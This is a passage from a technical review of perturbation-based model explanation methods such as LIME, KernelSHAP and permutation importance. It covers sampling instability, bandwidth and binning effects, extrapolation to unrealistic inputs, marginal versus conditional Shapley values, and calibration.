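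Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simple model, f = x1 + 0.75·x2 + 0.7·x3, with independent features and no noise in the output. With 1,000 samples, x1 always entered first, but x3 entered before x2 in about 20% of runs. An explanation limited to two features would have listed the wrong second feature in those runs.

Because the model is linear, an ordinary least-squares fit with all three features would recover the coefficients 1, 0.75 and 0.7 exactly from any of these samples. Only the order of selection is unstable. In 1,000 random draws, two unrelated columns typically have a chance correlation of about 0.03, which is often enough to offset a difference of 0.05 between two coefficients.

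### How many samples are enough

Drawing more samples reduces the disagreement between runs, but the number needed depends on how close the features are in importance. Zhou and colleagues derived a rule for choosing that number from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve.

Let c1 and c2 measure how strongly the two leading candidates correlate with the residual, with c1 the larger. Each is an average over n samples. The difference c1 − c2 therefore has a variance of s²/n, where s² is the variance that a single sample would give. A second run has an independent error of the same size, so the results of the two runs differ from each other with a variance of 2s²/n. The second run will keep the same order with a probability of at least 1 − α if

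c1 − c2 > Zα × √(2s²/n)

For a probability of 95%, Zα is 1.645. Now let Zp be the value actually observed, (c1 − c2) / √(2s²/n). As n grows, the difference on top stays roughly constant while the square root below it shrinks, so Zp grows in proportion to √n. The number of samples n′ that would bring it up to Zα is therefore

n′ = n × (Zα / Zp)²

If a run with 1,000 samples gives Zp = 0.5, then n′ = 1,000 × (1.645 / 0.5)², or about 10,800. If Zp is 0.1, n′ is about 270,000. If the two features are exactly tied, no number of samples is enough.

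S-LIME (stabilized LIME) applies this test each time a feature enters. If the test fails, it draws more samples and starts again, up to a maximum that the user sets. With a maximum of 10,000, the index for the single tumour rose to 1.00 for the first four comparisons and 0.85 for the fifth, where two features had almost equal influence. For the sepsis patients, a maximum of 100,000 raised the averages to between 0.78 and 1.00, but this can require a hundred times as many queries as the original run.

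The first estimate of n′ is rough. At Zp = 0.5, the observed difference is smaller than its sampling error, so the true difference could easily be zero or several times larger. The procedure therefore tests again after drawing the new samples. The 95% applies to each choice separately, so if five independent choices each only just pass, two runs will agree on all five about 77% of the time.

### Error bars for scores

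When two features are nearly tied, it may be more useful to report the tie than to use 100,000 queries to determine which ranks higher. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that calculate which values of the surrogate's coefficients are plausible given the samples. They give the same central estimates as the ordinary methods but add a credible interval around each one, which should contain the true coefficient with a stated probability, such as 95%.

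One example comes from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. With 100 samples, the intervals around the leading features' importance scores overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were narrower and "Female" clearly ranked first. Ordinary LIME gave contradictory rankings at the two sample sizes and did not indicate that the first was unreliable.

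To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues calculated them from 100 samples and counted how often they contained the scores from a run with 10,000. Ideally, the rate would be 95%. Across two tabular datasets and two collections of images, it was 91–97% for BayesLIME and 88–98% for BayesSHAP. So the intervals are roughly right, though BayesSHAP's are sometimes too narrow.

They also derived a formula for the total number of samples N that a user needs:

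N = 4E / [w × (W / 1.96)²]

Here W is how far a 95% interval may extend on either side of the score, w is the average weight of a sample, and E is the surrogate's average squared error in a small trial run. If E = 0.01 and w = 0.5, an interval of ±0.02 takes about 770 samples and one of ±0.01 takes about 3,070. Halving the interval always takes four times as many samples.

The noise enters the formula through E. The model itself isn't random, and if a straight line fitted its outputs perfectly, every sufficiently large sample would give the same coefficients. Where the line fits badly, the coefficients depend on which altered inputs happen to be in the sample. No default number of samples can therefore suit every input. For images of the digit 4, the number of extra samples needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the widest intervals that Slack and colleagues tried, and up to 20,000 for narrower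 ones.

The same researchers reduced the noise without adding queries by choosing samples on which the current surrogate is most uncertain. They then repeated the stability test of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which compares the explanations of neighbouring inputs. With the same number of queries, stability improved by 53% on average, although BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on a dataset of German loan applications. This suggests that part of the instability between neighbouring inputs is sampling noise.

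A small user study gave some support to the uncertainty estimates. For each of 15 images of digits, Slack and colleagues produced explanations with various sample sizes, then kept the BayesLIME explanation with the least estimated error and the LIME explanation with the best ordinary fit. They hid the features that each explanation ranked highest and asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science to name the digit. The participants were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME. A higher error rate is better here because it means the hidden features carried more of the information. But the participants never saw the error bars, so the study doesn't show whether error bars help people interpret scores.

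An interval around an importance score measures only the sampling noise at the chosen settings. With enough samples, it can become very narrow even if a different bandwidth would reverse the score.

### How the bandwidth can hide a feature

LIME ought to be most reliable on a linear model, since its surrogate is also linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed this case for the version of LIME for tables that divides each column into bins, by default four with equal numbers of data points. For each feature, the surrogate uses only whether a sample's value falls into the same bin as the input's value. They proved that, with enough samples, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so features that the model ignores get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise.

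The difficulty lies in the factor of proportionality. Their formula amounts to this:

score = slope × (average value inside the input's bin − average value outside it)

Both averages give more weight to samples close to the input, and the bandwidth sets how much more. If the two averages are equal, the score is zero however steep the slope. This happens when the centre of the weighted samples lies exactly in the middle of the bin. With a very narrow bandwidth, the centre lies at the input. As the bandwidth grows, the centre moves towards the average of the data and can cross the middle of the bin on the way.

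For example, take a column with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, following a bell curve, and a model whose output rises by 1 for each unit of this column. The input has the value 0.5, which falls into the bin from 0 to 0.67. The formula gives these scores:

| Bandwidth | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.13 |
| Very large | +0.43 |

Every row uses the same model and input, with no sampling noise. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the score is negative even though a higher value always raises the output. This happens because the weighted samples centre on 0.4, slightly above the middle of the bin, so the average value is higher outside the bin than inside.

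Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect in a simulation with ten features, of which the model used only two: f = 10·x1 − 10·x2. With a bandwidth of 1, the scores for x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the eight unused features scored near zero. Even at this bandwidth the sizes were misleading, because the model's slopes for x1 and x2 are equally steep. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the score for x2 also fell to about zero while x1 kept a clear non-zero score, so a user would have concluded that the model relied on x1 alone.

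This analysis used the true distance between a sample and the input. The standard LIME software instead counts the columns in which the sample and the input fall into different bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed that version and found that the bandwidth has no effect on the scores when the model is linear.

The number of bins can still reduce a feature's score to zero. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 5 and has an average of 2.5, while the other three bins average −0.83, so the score is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the input's bin runs from −2 to 2. That bin and the other four both average 0, so the score is 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of bins from four to five in an experiment of this kind, the scores of all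 ten features dropped to nearly zero.

Bins also affect how similar the explanations for neighbouring inputs are. Inputs in the same bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently, while inputs on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this could explain some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found.

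For nonlinear models, the bandwidth affects the scores even in the standard software. On a dataset of wine measurements, Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times at each of many bandwidths and found that one feature's score changed sign as the bandwidth grew. They recommend a large bandwidth because the scores stabilize there, and they consider the software's default satisfactory. However, a large bandwidth also makes the scores less local.

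### When a narrow bandwidth leaves nothing to explain

A smaller bandwidth can make an explanation less faithful, even though a complicated function looks simpler from close up. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found this in a separate paper also called *S-LIME*. With the bins switched off, they explained a random forest trained on wine data. Increasing the bandwidth from its default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features, and reducing it to 0.1 gave every feature a score of exactly zero.

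LIME draws its samples without regard to the bandwidth and weights them afterwards. A sample at a distance of 1 from the input gets a weight of exp(−1/σ²), which is 0.17 for a bandwidth of 0.75 but about 10⁻⁴³ for a bandwidth of 0.1. With the narrower bandwidth, almost all the weight is on the input itself, which alone can't determine a slope. A least-squares fit could in principle still use the tiny weights on the other samples, as in the two-feature example at the start, where a narrow bandwidth gave the leave-one-out scores. But LIME's default fit also penalises large coefficients, and once the weights are small enough, the penalty affects the coefficients more than the data do.

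Gaudel and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling from a region whose size depends on the bandwidth, so that a narrow setting still leaves plenty of nearby samples. As the region shrinks, the scores approach the model's gradient, much as in the version of LIME that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. That doesn't help with a random forest, because its output is flat between thresholds and every slope is zero in a small enough region. Gaudel and colleagues call such scores mathematically consistent but useless.

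A user can't identify the right bandwidth by how well the surrogate fits, either. For the two wines examined in detail, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output, and the fit didn't always improve as the bandwidth grew. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes the choice as especially hard when there are many features. There seems to be no general rule for it. A user can at least compute the scores at several bandwidths and treat a score's sign as undetermined if it changes between them.

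### What the baseline does to SHAP

KernelSHAP has no bandwidth, since its weights follow from the number of features. The choice that matters most is the background data. For a linear model, as Garreau and von Luxburg note, the score of a feature has a simple form:

score = coefficient × (value − average value in the background data)

Suppose a linear model adds €2,000 to the price of a house for each square metre, and the house has 100 square metres. If the background houses average 80 square metres, floor area scores +€40,000. If they average 120, it scores −€40,000. Both scores are exact, but they differ because the first compares the house with typical smaller houses and the second with typical larger ones. A report that gives only the score omits what the house was compared with.

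Some of the variation from the background is also due to chance. Because every background row adds queries, analysts often use a small random sample. The average of 40 random rows typically differs from the full dataset's average by about a sixth of a standard deviation. For a house of nearly average size, this can be enough to change the sign of the score for size. Sampling more feature subsets doesn't help, because each run still compares the house with the same 40 rows.

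### An experiment with rounded ages

Some choices that can affect an explanation are made before the explanation method runs. For example, a data engineer may store a person's age in years or as an age group, usually for reasons unrelated to explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how much this choice changes explanations and, unusually, compared the effect with the noise from rerunning the methods.

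A random forest of 200 trees used 12 features from 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was 86% accurate on new records. Patel then froze the forest and replaced each age in its input with the midpoint of an age group. There were three, five or ten groups, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three groups, everyone under about 41 got the age 29.2 when the groups had equal width, and everyone from 44 to 90 got the age 67 when they had equal numbers.

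Patel explained the same 120 census records in each of the six conditions. KernelSHAP used 1,500 feature subsets and 40 background rows, and LIME used 5,000 samples. Patel turned off LIME's own binning, which would have grouped the ages in the control condition too. Patel also ran each method several times on the original ages, with a different random seed each time. The rerun noise is the typical change in the age score between two of these runs.

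| Age groups | SHAP: change ÷ rerun noise | LIME: change ÷ rerun noise | Records with a new predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3 of equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5 of equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10 of equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

The SHAP score for age changed by more than the rerun noise in all six conditions, but the LIME score did so in only two, both with three groups. One of those two changes was marginal, falling just below the noise when Patel expressed the scores as shares of the total.

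The LIME scores changed in every condition, so without the reruns they would have looked like six positive findings. But most of the difference between one LIME run on the original ages and another on ages in ten groups comes from random sampling. A change smaller than the rerun noise is not evidence that the new setting had an effect. Checking this takes only a few extra runs, and Patel recommends it for any claim that a processing step makes explanations unstable.

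Grouping the ages did affect LIME, but the effect was too small for a user to notice between two ordinary runs. Each comparison between original and grouped ages used the same random draws, so any change must have come from the grouping, whereas the noise figure compares different draws. Researchers can detect such small effects by sharing the random draws or by averaging many runs.

SHAP's larger response isn't necessarily a fault. KernelSHAP mixes values from the explained record with values from background rows, and grouping the ages before or after the mixing gives the same result. Explaining the forest with grouped ages is therefore the same as explaining the original forest after changing the ages of the person and the background people to their grouped values. If the forest receives 67 instead of 44, the score for age ought to change.

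More surprisingly, the predictions changed little. Between one and seven of the 120 records got a new class, and the typical change in predicted probability was at most 0.0052. With three groups of equal width, the typical change in the SHAP score for age was 0.0215, about four times as large. Depending on the condition, between 45% and 94% of the records kept their predicted class while their age score changed by well more than the rerun noise. Someone who checks only that a new processing step preserves accuracy will miss these changes in the SHAP scores.

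Patel offers three possible reasons why LIME responded less. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, so a change in the output must change some score, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME also fits a straight line across several age groups, which may smooth out the steps between them. Its scores also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs, which could hide a real effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but if either of the last two is right, LIME's apparent stability is unreliable. The results come from a single feature, dataset and type of model.

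The rankings hardly changed. In every condition, the typical record kept the same top three features. The rank correlation between the original and new order of all 12 features, where 1 means an identical order, was typically at least 0.979. For LIME, rerunning the method on the original ages changed the order more than grouping the ages did, with a correlation of 0.944 between the two runs.

This null result is partly due to the measure. With 12 features, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation only to 0.993, and moving one feature by two places lowers it to 0.979. Since the experiment altered only one feature, the correlation was unlikely to fall far. Yet under the coarsest grouping, age moved by at least one place in 80% of records with SHAP and 62% with LIME. The unchanged top three are better evidence for the null result. Someone who uses an explanation only as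 a shortlist would have seen no change in this experiment, but the score for age that someone might quote to justify a decision would have been different.

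## What happens when perturbed inputs are unrealistic

Suppose a medical model takes both sex and pregnancy status as features. Permutation importance shuffles the pregnancy column to measure its effect, so the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. This example comes from *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019). *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

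The training data contain no pregnant men, so nothing in them determines what the model should return for one. The model still returns a number, which goes into the score. Predicting for inputs unlike the training data is called extrapolation. LIME, SHAP with the marginal rule and occlusion with a grey square can also cause it, because they replace some features without regard to the rest.

### A simulation with known answers

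To find out how much extrapolation distorts the scores, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula they had chosen themselves:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + a little noise

Each feature takes values between 0 and 1, so its coefficient shows how much it matters. The features are independent except for x1 and x2, which had a correlation of 0.9 in the main test. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 observations, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulated datasets.

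When all ten features were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. With the correlation, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear regression kept the correct order. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

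The linear regression also has to extrapolate, but it extends a straight line, and the true relationship in this simulation is linear. Hooker and Mentch proved that the expected importance of a feature in such a model is 2β² times the sum of its squared deviations from the mean, where β is the feature's coefficient, so the formula has no term for correlation between features.

### Why trees extrapolate badly

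Hooker and Mentch explain the forest's error with a simpler case. The outcome is x1 plus noise, x2 has no effect, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling x2 should therefore do no harm, but it does:

1. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, called leaves, by asking whether a feature exceeds a threshold. Its prediction for an input is the average outcome of the training points in the same leaf.
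2. Since x1 and x2 are nearly equal in the training data, a threshold on x2 sorts the outcomes almost as well as one on x1. Some of the forest's trees therefore use x2.
3. Shuffling turns a point such as (0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9). The correct prediction is still 0.1, but there are no training points nearby.
4. Every leaf contains training points, so the leaf around (0.1, 0.9) must stretch to where the data are. In some trees it reaches down to points near (0.1, 0.1), and in others it reaches across to points near (0.9, 0.9).
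5. The first kind of tree predicts about 0.1 and the second about 0.9. If the forest has equal numbers of both, it predicts 0.5.

The error rises, and x2 gets a positive score. The score is accurate in a sense, since the forest does use x2. But on real inputs it makes almost no difference whether a tree splits on x1 or x2, so most of the score comes from inputs that never occur.

When both features affect the outcome, as in the larger simulation, the model also splits on them more often, because they rise together and so have a strong combined influence.

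Neural networks make less systematic extrapolation errors than tree-based models. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data of this kind and found that their predictions varied much more away from the training data. This variation also increases the error after shuffling, which makes a feature look more important.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and again found inflated scores for the forest, but hardly any for the network. Their networks explained about 99% of the variation in new data, and their forests explained 85%. How badly a network extrapolates seems to depend on the details of its training.

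### A score of 448 for a house worth 6

A linear model can be the worst of the three if it includes interactions. Borgonovo and colleagues trained several models on the Boston housing data. A linear regression with a term for every pair of features was the most accurate on held-out houses, explaining 92% of the variation in house values.

In this model, shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the average squared error by about 220. Predicting the average value for every house would give an error of 84. When Borgonovo and colleagues kept the shuffled values realistic, the increase was 0.72.

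SHAP had the same problem. It gave the property tax rate a score of 448 for a house that the model valued at 6.0. One of the altered versions of this house used to calculate the score had a predicted value of −1,000. The Shapley values for a house have a fixed total, so other scores have to cancel out the 448. The scores for access to highways went as low as about −400.

The forest, which did worst in the simulation, was hardly affected here. So neither a model's type nor its accuracy on real data reliably predicts how it will extrapolate. A simple check is to look at the predictions for the altered inputs, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, because impossible values such as a house price of −1,000 are easy to spot.

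*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes a formal test for extrapolation in random forests. The test measures how far each shuffled input lies from the training points in its leaves, and compares this distance with the result of shuffling a column of pure noise. The noise column is added before training and can't be related to any other feature. A larger distance than the noise column gives indicates extrapolation. In simulations, the test detected correlated features and also a pair that was uncorrelated but dependent (the sine and cosine of the same angle). It breaks down with many features because all distances become similar.

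### Keeping the altered inputs realistic

The main remedies either draw more plausible replacement values or train a new model so that no values need replacing. All of them require more computation than a simple shuffle.

Conditional removal needs replacement values that fit the other features. Hooker and Mentch could calculate these exactly because they had generated the data, but analysts normally have to estimate them with another model. The software package described in *xplainfi* (2026) offers several such models, including conditional inference trees, which can handle a mixture of numbers and categories, and adversarial random forests, which are more flexible but need more computation. Foote and Krizanc report that one common version of conditional permutation works well on up to about 500 observations but becomes impractical as the dataset grows.

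**Retraining** means dropping a feature, or shuffling it in the training data, then fitting a new model. The evaluation uses only real inputs, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. But each feature needs its own model, and one gene-expression dataset that Foote and Krizanc mention has 12,600 features. The result also describes what can be predicted without the feature, which isn't the same as how the original model uses it.

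Hooker and Mentch used data on hourly bicycle rentals to compare a random forest's ordinary permutation scores with scores from shuffling each feature and retraining the model. Temperature looked important by the ordinary method but quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst who picked features by the ordinary scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

**Restricted permutation**, the approach of Borgonovo and colleagues, shuffles only the part of a feature that the others don't predict. For the number of rooms in a house, the steps are:

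1. Convert every column to a bell curve by rank, so that the smallest value becomes the lowest point on the curve and so on.
2. Predict the number of rooms from the other features.
3. Shuffle the differences between the actual and predicted values among the houses, and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to numbers of rooms.

A large house that should have nine rooms might then get eight or ten, but not just one. Without the first and last steps, the method can still produce values outside the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the new inputs follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the data, meaning that the columns jointly follow a multidimensional bell curve after step 1.

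Real data may not meet this condition. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried a second method with the same guarantee, which generates artificial copies of the columns, called knockoffs. In theory the two methods should agree, but for the zoning feature in the Boston data one gave 0.72 and the other 54, so at least one must still be far off.

Methods that keep inputs realistic give low scores to correlated features, because the other features carry much of the same information. Better estimation can't solve this problem, which Hooker and Mentch call the compensation effect. In their simulation, the true importance of x1 is 0.167 when all features are independent. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that its conditional importance falls to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, which is below the score of x7, a feature with half the coefficient.

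Hooker and Mentch nevertheless recommend these alternatives over ordinary shuffling. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that underestimating a feature's importance is as serious as extrapolating. They show that for a linear model with two normally distributed features of equal variance, each feature's conditional importance is β²(1 − ρ²), where β is its coefficient and ρ is the correlation between the features. As the correlation approaches 1, both features' scores approach zero, however much the model relies on the pair.

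One way to detect this is to test the two features together. If each row in the ten-feature simulation gets another row's values for both x1 and x2, the true formula's average squared error rises by about 0.63, nearly twenty times the conditional score of either feature alone. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove the features together and retrain the model.

As an alternative, Zhu and Apley propose moving a feature only in small steps. They measure how the output changes as the feature crosses a narrow interval, using rows whose values already lie in that interval, and then add up the changes along paths through the data. This stays close to real inputs and doesn't penalise correlation, but the results may depend on the details of the method. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two other scores based on small steps. One ranked x1 and x2 level with x3, x4 and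 x5, consistent with their coefficients, but the other gave a wrong ranking.

### How conditional removal affects stability

Realistic replacement values also change how stable the scores are. In Lin and colleagues' theorem on neighbouring inputs, the factor L, which is the model's Lipschitz constant, becomes the larger factor L + 2BM under conditional removal.

The extra term arises because the replacement values depend on the input. If two houses differ slightly in floor area, the marginal rule draws their room counts from the same set of houses, whereas the conditional rule draws from two slightly different sets. M limits how fast these sets can change. If the features are independent, M is zero. For two bell-shaped features with equal spread and correlation ρ, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives

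M = ½ √(2ρ / (1 − ρ²))

This is 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 5 at 0.99. For a model that returns a probability, B is 1, so the extra term is 2M. Conditional removal is therefore least stable where features are strongly correlated, which is also where the marginal rule produces the most unrealistic inputs. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their test with a logistic regression, where conditional Shapley values changed more than the others when the input changed, and the changes grew with the correlation.

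If the model changes and the input stays the same, conditional removal is more stable. Lin and colleagues proved that

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ h(summary) × (largest difference between f and f′)

where f and f′ are the two models. For a fixed baseline or marginal draws, the largest difference is taken over all conceivable inputs. For conditional draws, only realistic inputs count. The reason is that v(S) is an average of outputs, and under the conditional rule all of these come from realistic inputs. If two models agree on every realistic input, the averages are the same, and so are the scores. But if 40% of the altered inputs are unrealistic, v(S) can differ by as much as 0.4 between two models that return the same probabilities for all real data.

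To test this, Lin and colleagues built two logistic regressions for data in which x1 and x2 were always equal. One had a coefficient of 5 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the other had the reverse. They made the same predictions for every realistic input. The models' conditional Shapley values were almost identical, while their baseline and marginal values could differ widely. A biased model can also look harmless, because its behaviour on unrealistic inputs can influence the scores without affecting any real decision.

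### True to the model or true to the data

These two regressions may not deserve the same scores. If x1 changes while x2 stays fixed, the first model's output changes and the second's doesn't. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an explanation should show this difference. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the dispute as a choice between two aims. Marginal scores credit only the features the model uses, which makes them true to the model, while conditional scores are true to the data because they share credit among features that carry the same information.

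Suppose a model values houses at €2,000 per square metre and ignores the number of rooms. The average house has 100 square metres, and houses with nine rooms have 260 on average. For a house with 300 square metres and nine rooms, the two rules give these outputs:

| Known features | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Floor area | €600,000 | €600,000 |
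| Rooms | €200,000 | €520,000 |
| Both | €600,000 | €600,000 |

The marginal Shapley values are €400,000 for floor area and €0 for the number of rooms. The conditional values are €240,000 and €160,000. The number of rooms gets credit in the conditional values because it strongly predicts floor area, although changing it would not affect the valuation.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. The conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features the model used. Chen and colleagues point out that this can help reveal whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, though critics see it as a defect.

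They illustrate each aim with an experiment. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. For the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal one.

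The loan experiment is less informative than it looks, because the marginal ranking was bound to do well. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount by which the output falls when the feature is set to its average. For the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues also tested an alternative solution. They used a different kind of linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so the marginal scores are spread over those genes too.

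Both experiments also used linear models, for which extrapolation is not a problem if the relationship is linear. With a forest, marginal scores that are true to the model also reflect its predictions for pregnant men. Chen and colleagues are probably right that the choice depends on the purpose. But being true to a flexible model doesn't make marginal scores a reliable guide to how it treats real people.

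Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use it by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead calls the conditional version standard. Users who haven't checked the settings may not know which kind of score they have.

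The choice may matter less to the people who read the scores. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of Shapley values, some marginal and some conditional. Over 3,735 case reviews, none of the versions made decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation.

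### Overconfidence on altered inputs

Part of the problem with classifiers is that they are too confident or not confident enough about altered inputs. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 99% of the images it labels with 99% confidence should have the correct label. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that calibration is often poor after an explanation method removes some of the features.

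They proved that this affects the scores. Take the reduction in a classifier's average loss when it receives the features in S instead of none. This equals

baseline bias + information about the true class − calibration error

The middle term measures how much the model's output reveals about the true class, which is what an importance measure should capture. The baseline bias measures how far the output with every feature removed differs from the actual class frequencies. If the calibration error depends on which features are removed, a feature can gain or lose importance even though the information stays the same.

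A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, T = 2 turns a confidence of 99% into 91%. Practitioners usually choose a single T using unaltered inputs. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, divides the share of features removed into ranges and chooses a separate T for each range. They used 200 labelled examples per dataset, with ten altered versions of each example for every range.

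The table shows the largest calibration error for each of four image classifiers across all shares of removed patches, when black patches replace the removed ones. An error of zero means perfect calibration.

| Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

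For ViT, correcting the model on ordinary images made it worse on altered ones. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 7% to 92%.

Better calibration also improved the explanations. On an electricity price dataset, Decker and colleagues removed the three features with the highest average Shapley values and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original ranking, so ReCalX had identified features that were harder to do without. The scores also changed less between slightly different images. With black patches, the average change fell by 12–23% for LIME and by 5–23% for KernelSHAP, depending on the classifier. Poor calibration therefore seems to cause some of the instability between neighbouring inputs, but not most of it.

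The theory is weaker for single predictions. Decker and colleagues derived a limit on how far poor calibration can distort an individual explanation, but a limit that holds with 95% probability allows an average squared error of at least 4.9. This rules nothing out, because Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error cannot exceed 4. The evidence that calibration helps with individual explanations comes from the experiments.

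ReCalX also does not change how the model ranks the classes for any input, so a model that picks the wrong class for an impossible patient will still pick it after the correction, only with a different probability.

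## Which inputs the methods can handle

Most of the worked examples so far had two features, which allow only four combinations. A photograph or a long prompt has thousands of features, and many inputs contain words or categories that can't be increased or decreased by a small amount. The number and type of features both limit what perturbation-based methods can explain, although researchers have recently found ways to score much longer texts.

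### The cost of more features

Exact Shapley values need the model's output for all 2^d subsets of d features, so each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Under the marginal rule, each subset takes one model evaluation per background row. Patel's census experiment had 12 features and used 1,500 sampled subsets and 40 background rows, so each KernelSHAP explanation took 1,500 × 40 = 60,000 evaluations. Using all 4,096 subsets would have taken 163,840, less than three times as many. With 30 features and the same 40 rows, the exact calculation would take about 43 billion.

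A random forest can process 60,000 rows quickly, but a language model that takes one second per run would need almost 17 hours. Leave-one-out needs fewer runs, but scoring every word of a 10,000-word prompt would still take that model nearly three hours.

LIME lets the user choose the number of samples, so longer inputs don't require more model runs, but their scores are less reliable. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that the scores stabilize as the number of samples grows. The number needed to guarantee this rises roughly with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by about 500. LIME may need far fewer samples in practice, but the software's default is 5,000 regardless of the text's length.

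### Patches, categories and time

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Scoring each one would be slow and uninformative, since changing a single pixel rarely affects the output. Methods therefore score patches. Squares of 16 × 16 pixels reduce the number of features to 196, and squares of 32 × 32 reduce it to 49.

The choice of patches limits what an explanation can reveal. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays relies on a small hospital label in the corner of the image. If one patch covers both the label and part of the shoulder, its score doesn't show which one mattered. If the patches are much smaller than the label, removing one patch leaves the rest of the label readable, so leave-one-out may score every patch near zero.

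A category such as occupation has no natural small change, so a method can only swap one value for another, such as nurse for pilot. Many datasets store occupation as one column of zeros and ones per occupation. Changing these columns separately can produce a person with two occupations or none. An analyst can avoid this by treating the columns as one feature, but the score then depends on which occupations serve as replacements.

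Single values in a time series are hard to remove in a meaningful way. If a model reads a patient's heart rate every hour, setting one hour to zero simulates a cardiac arrest. Replacing it with the average of the hours before and after may change almost nothing, because neighbouring values carry much the same information. Scoring blocks of several hours helps, but someone must choose where the blocks begin and end. A delay is even harder to represent by removing values, because it shifts them all in time without deleting any.

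Gohel, Singh and Mohanty (2021), in *Explainable AI*, warn that an explanation method that suits one medium may not suit another. Video is difficult because even a ten-second clip, at 25 frames per second and 196 patches per frame, has 49,000 patches, and most of them look nearly the same in the next frame.

### Deleting words

By default, LIME treats each distinct word in a text as one feature and deletes all its occurrences together. In the review "The food was good but the service was not good", "good" therefore gets a single score that combines the praise and the complaint. LIME also gives no score to word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same features, so if a model responds differently to them, LIME can only attribute the difference to the words.

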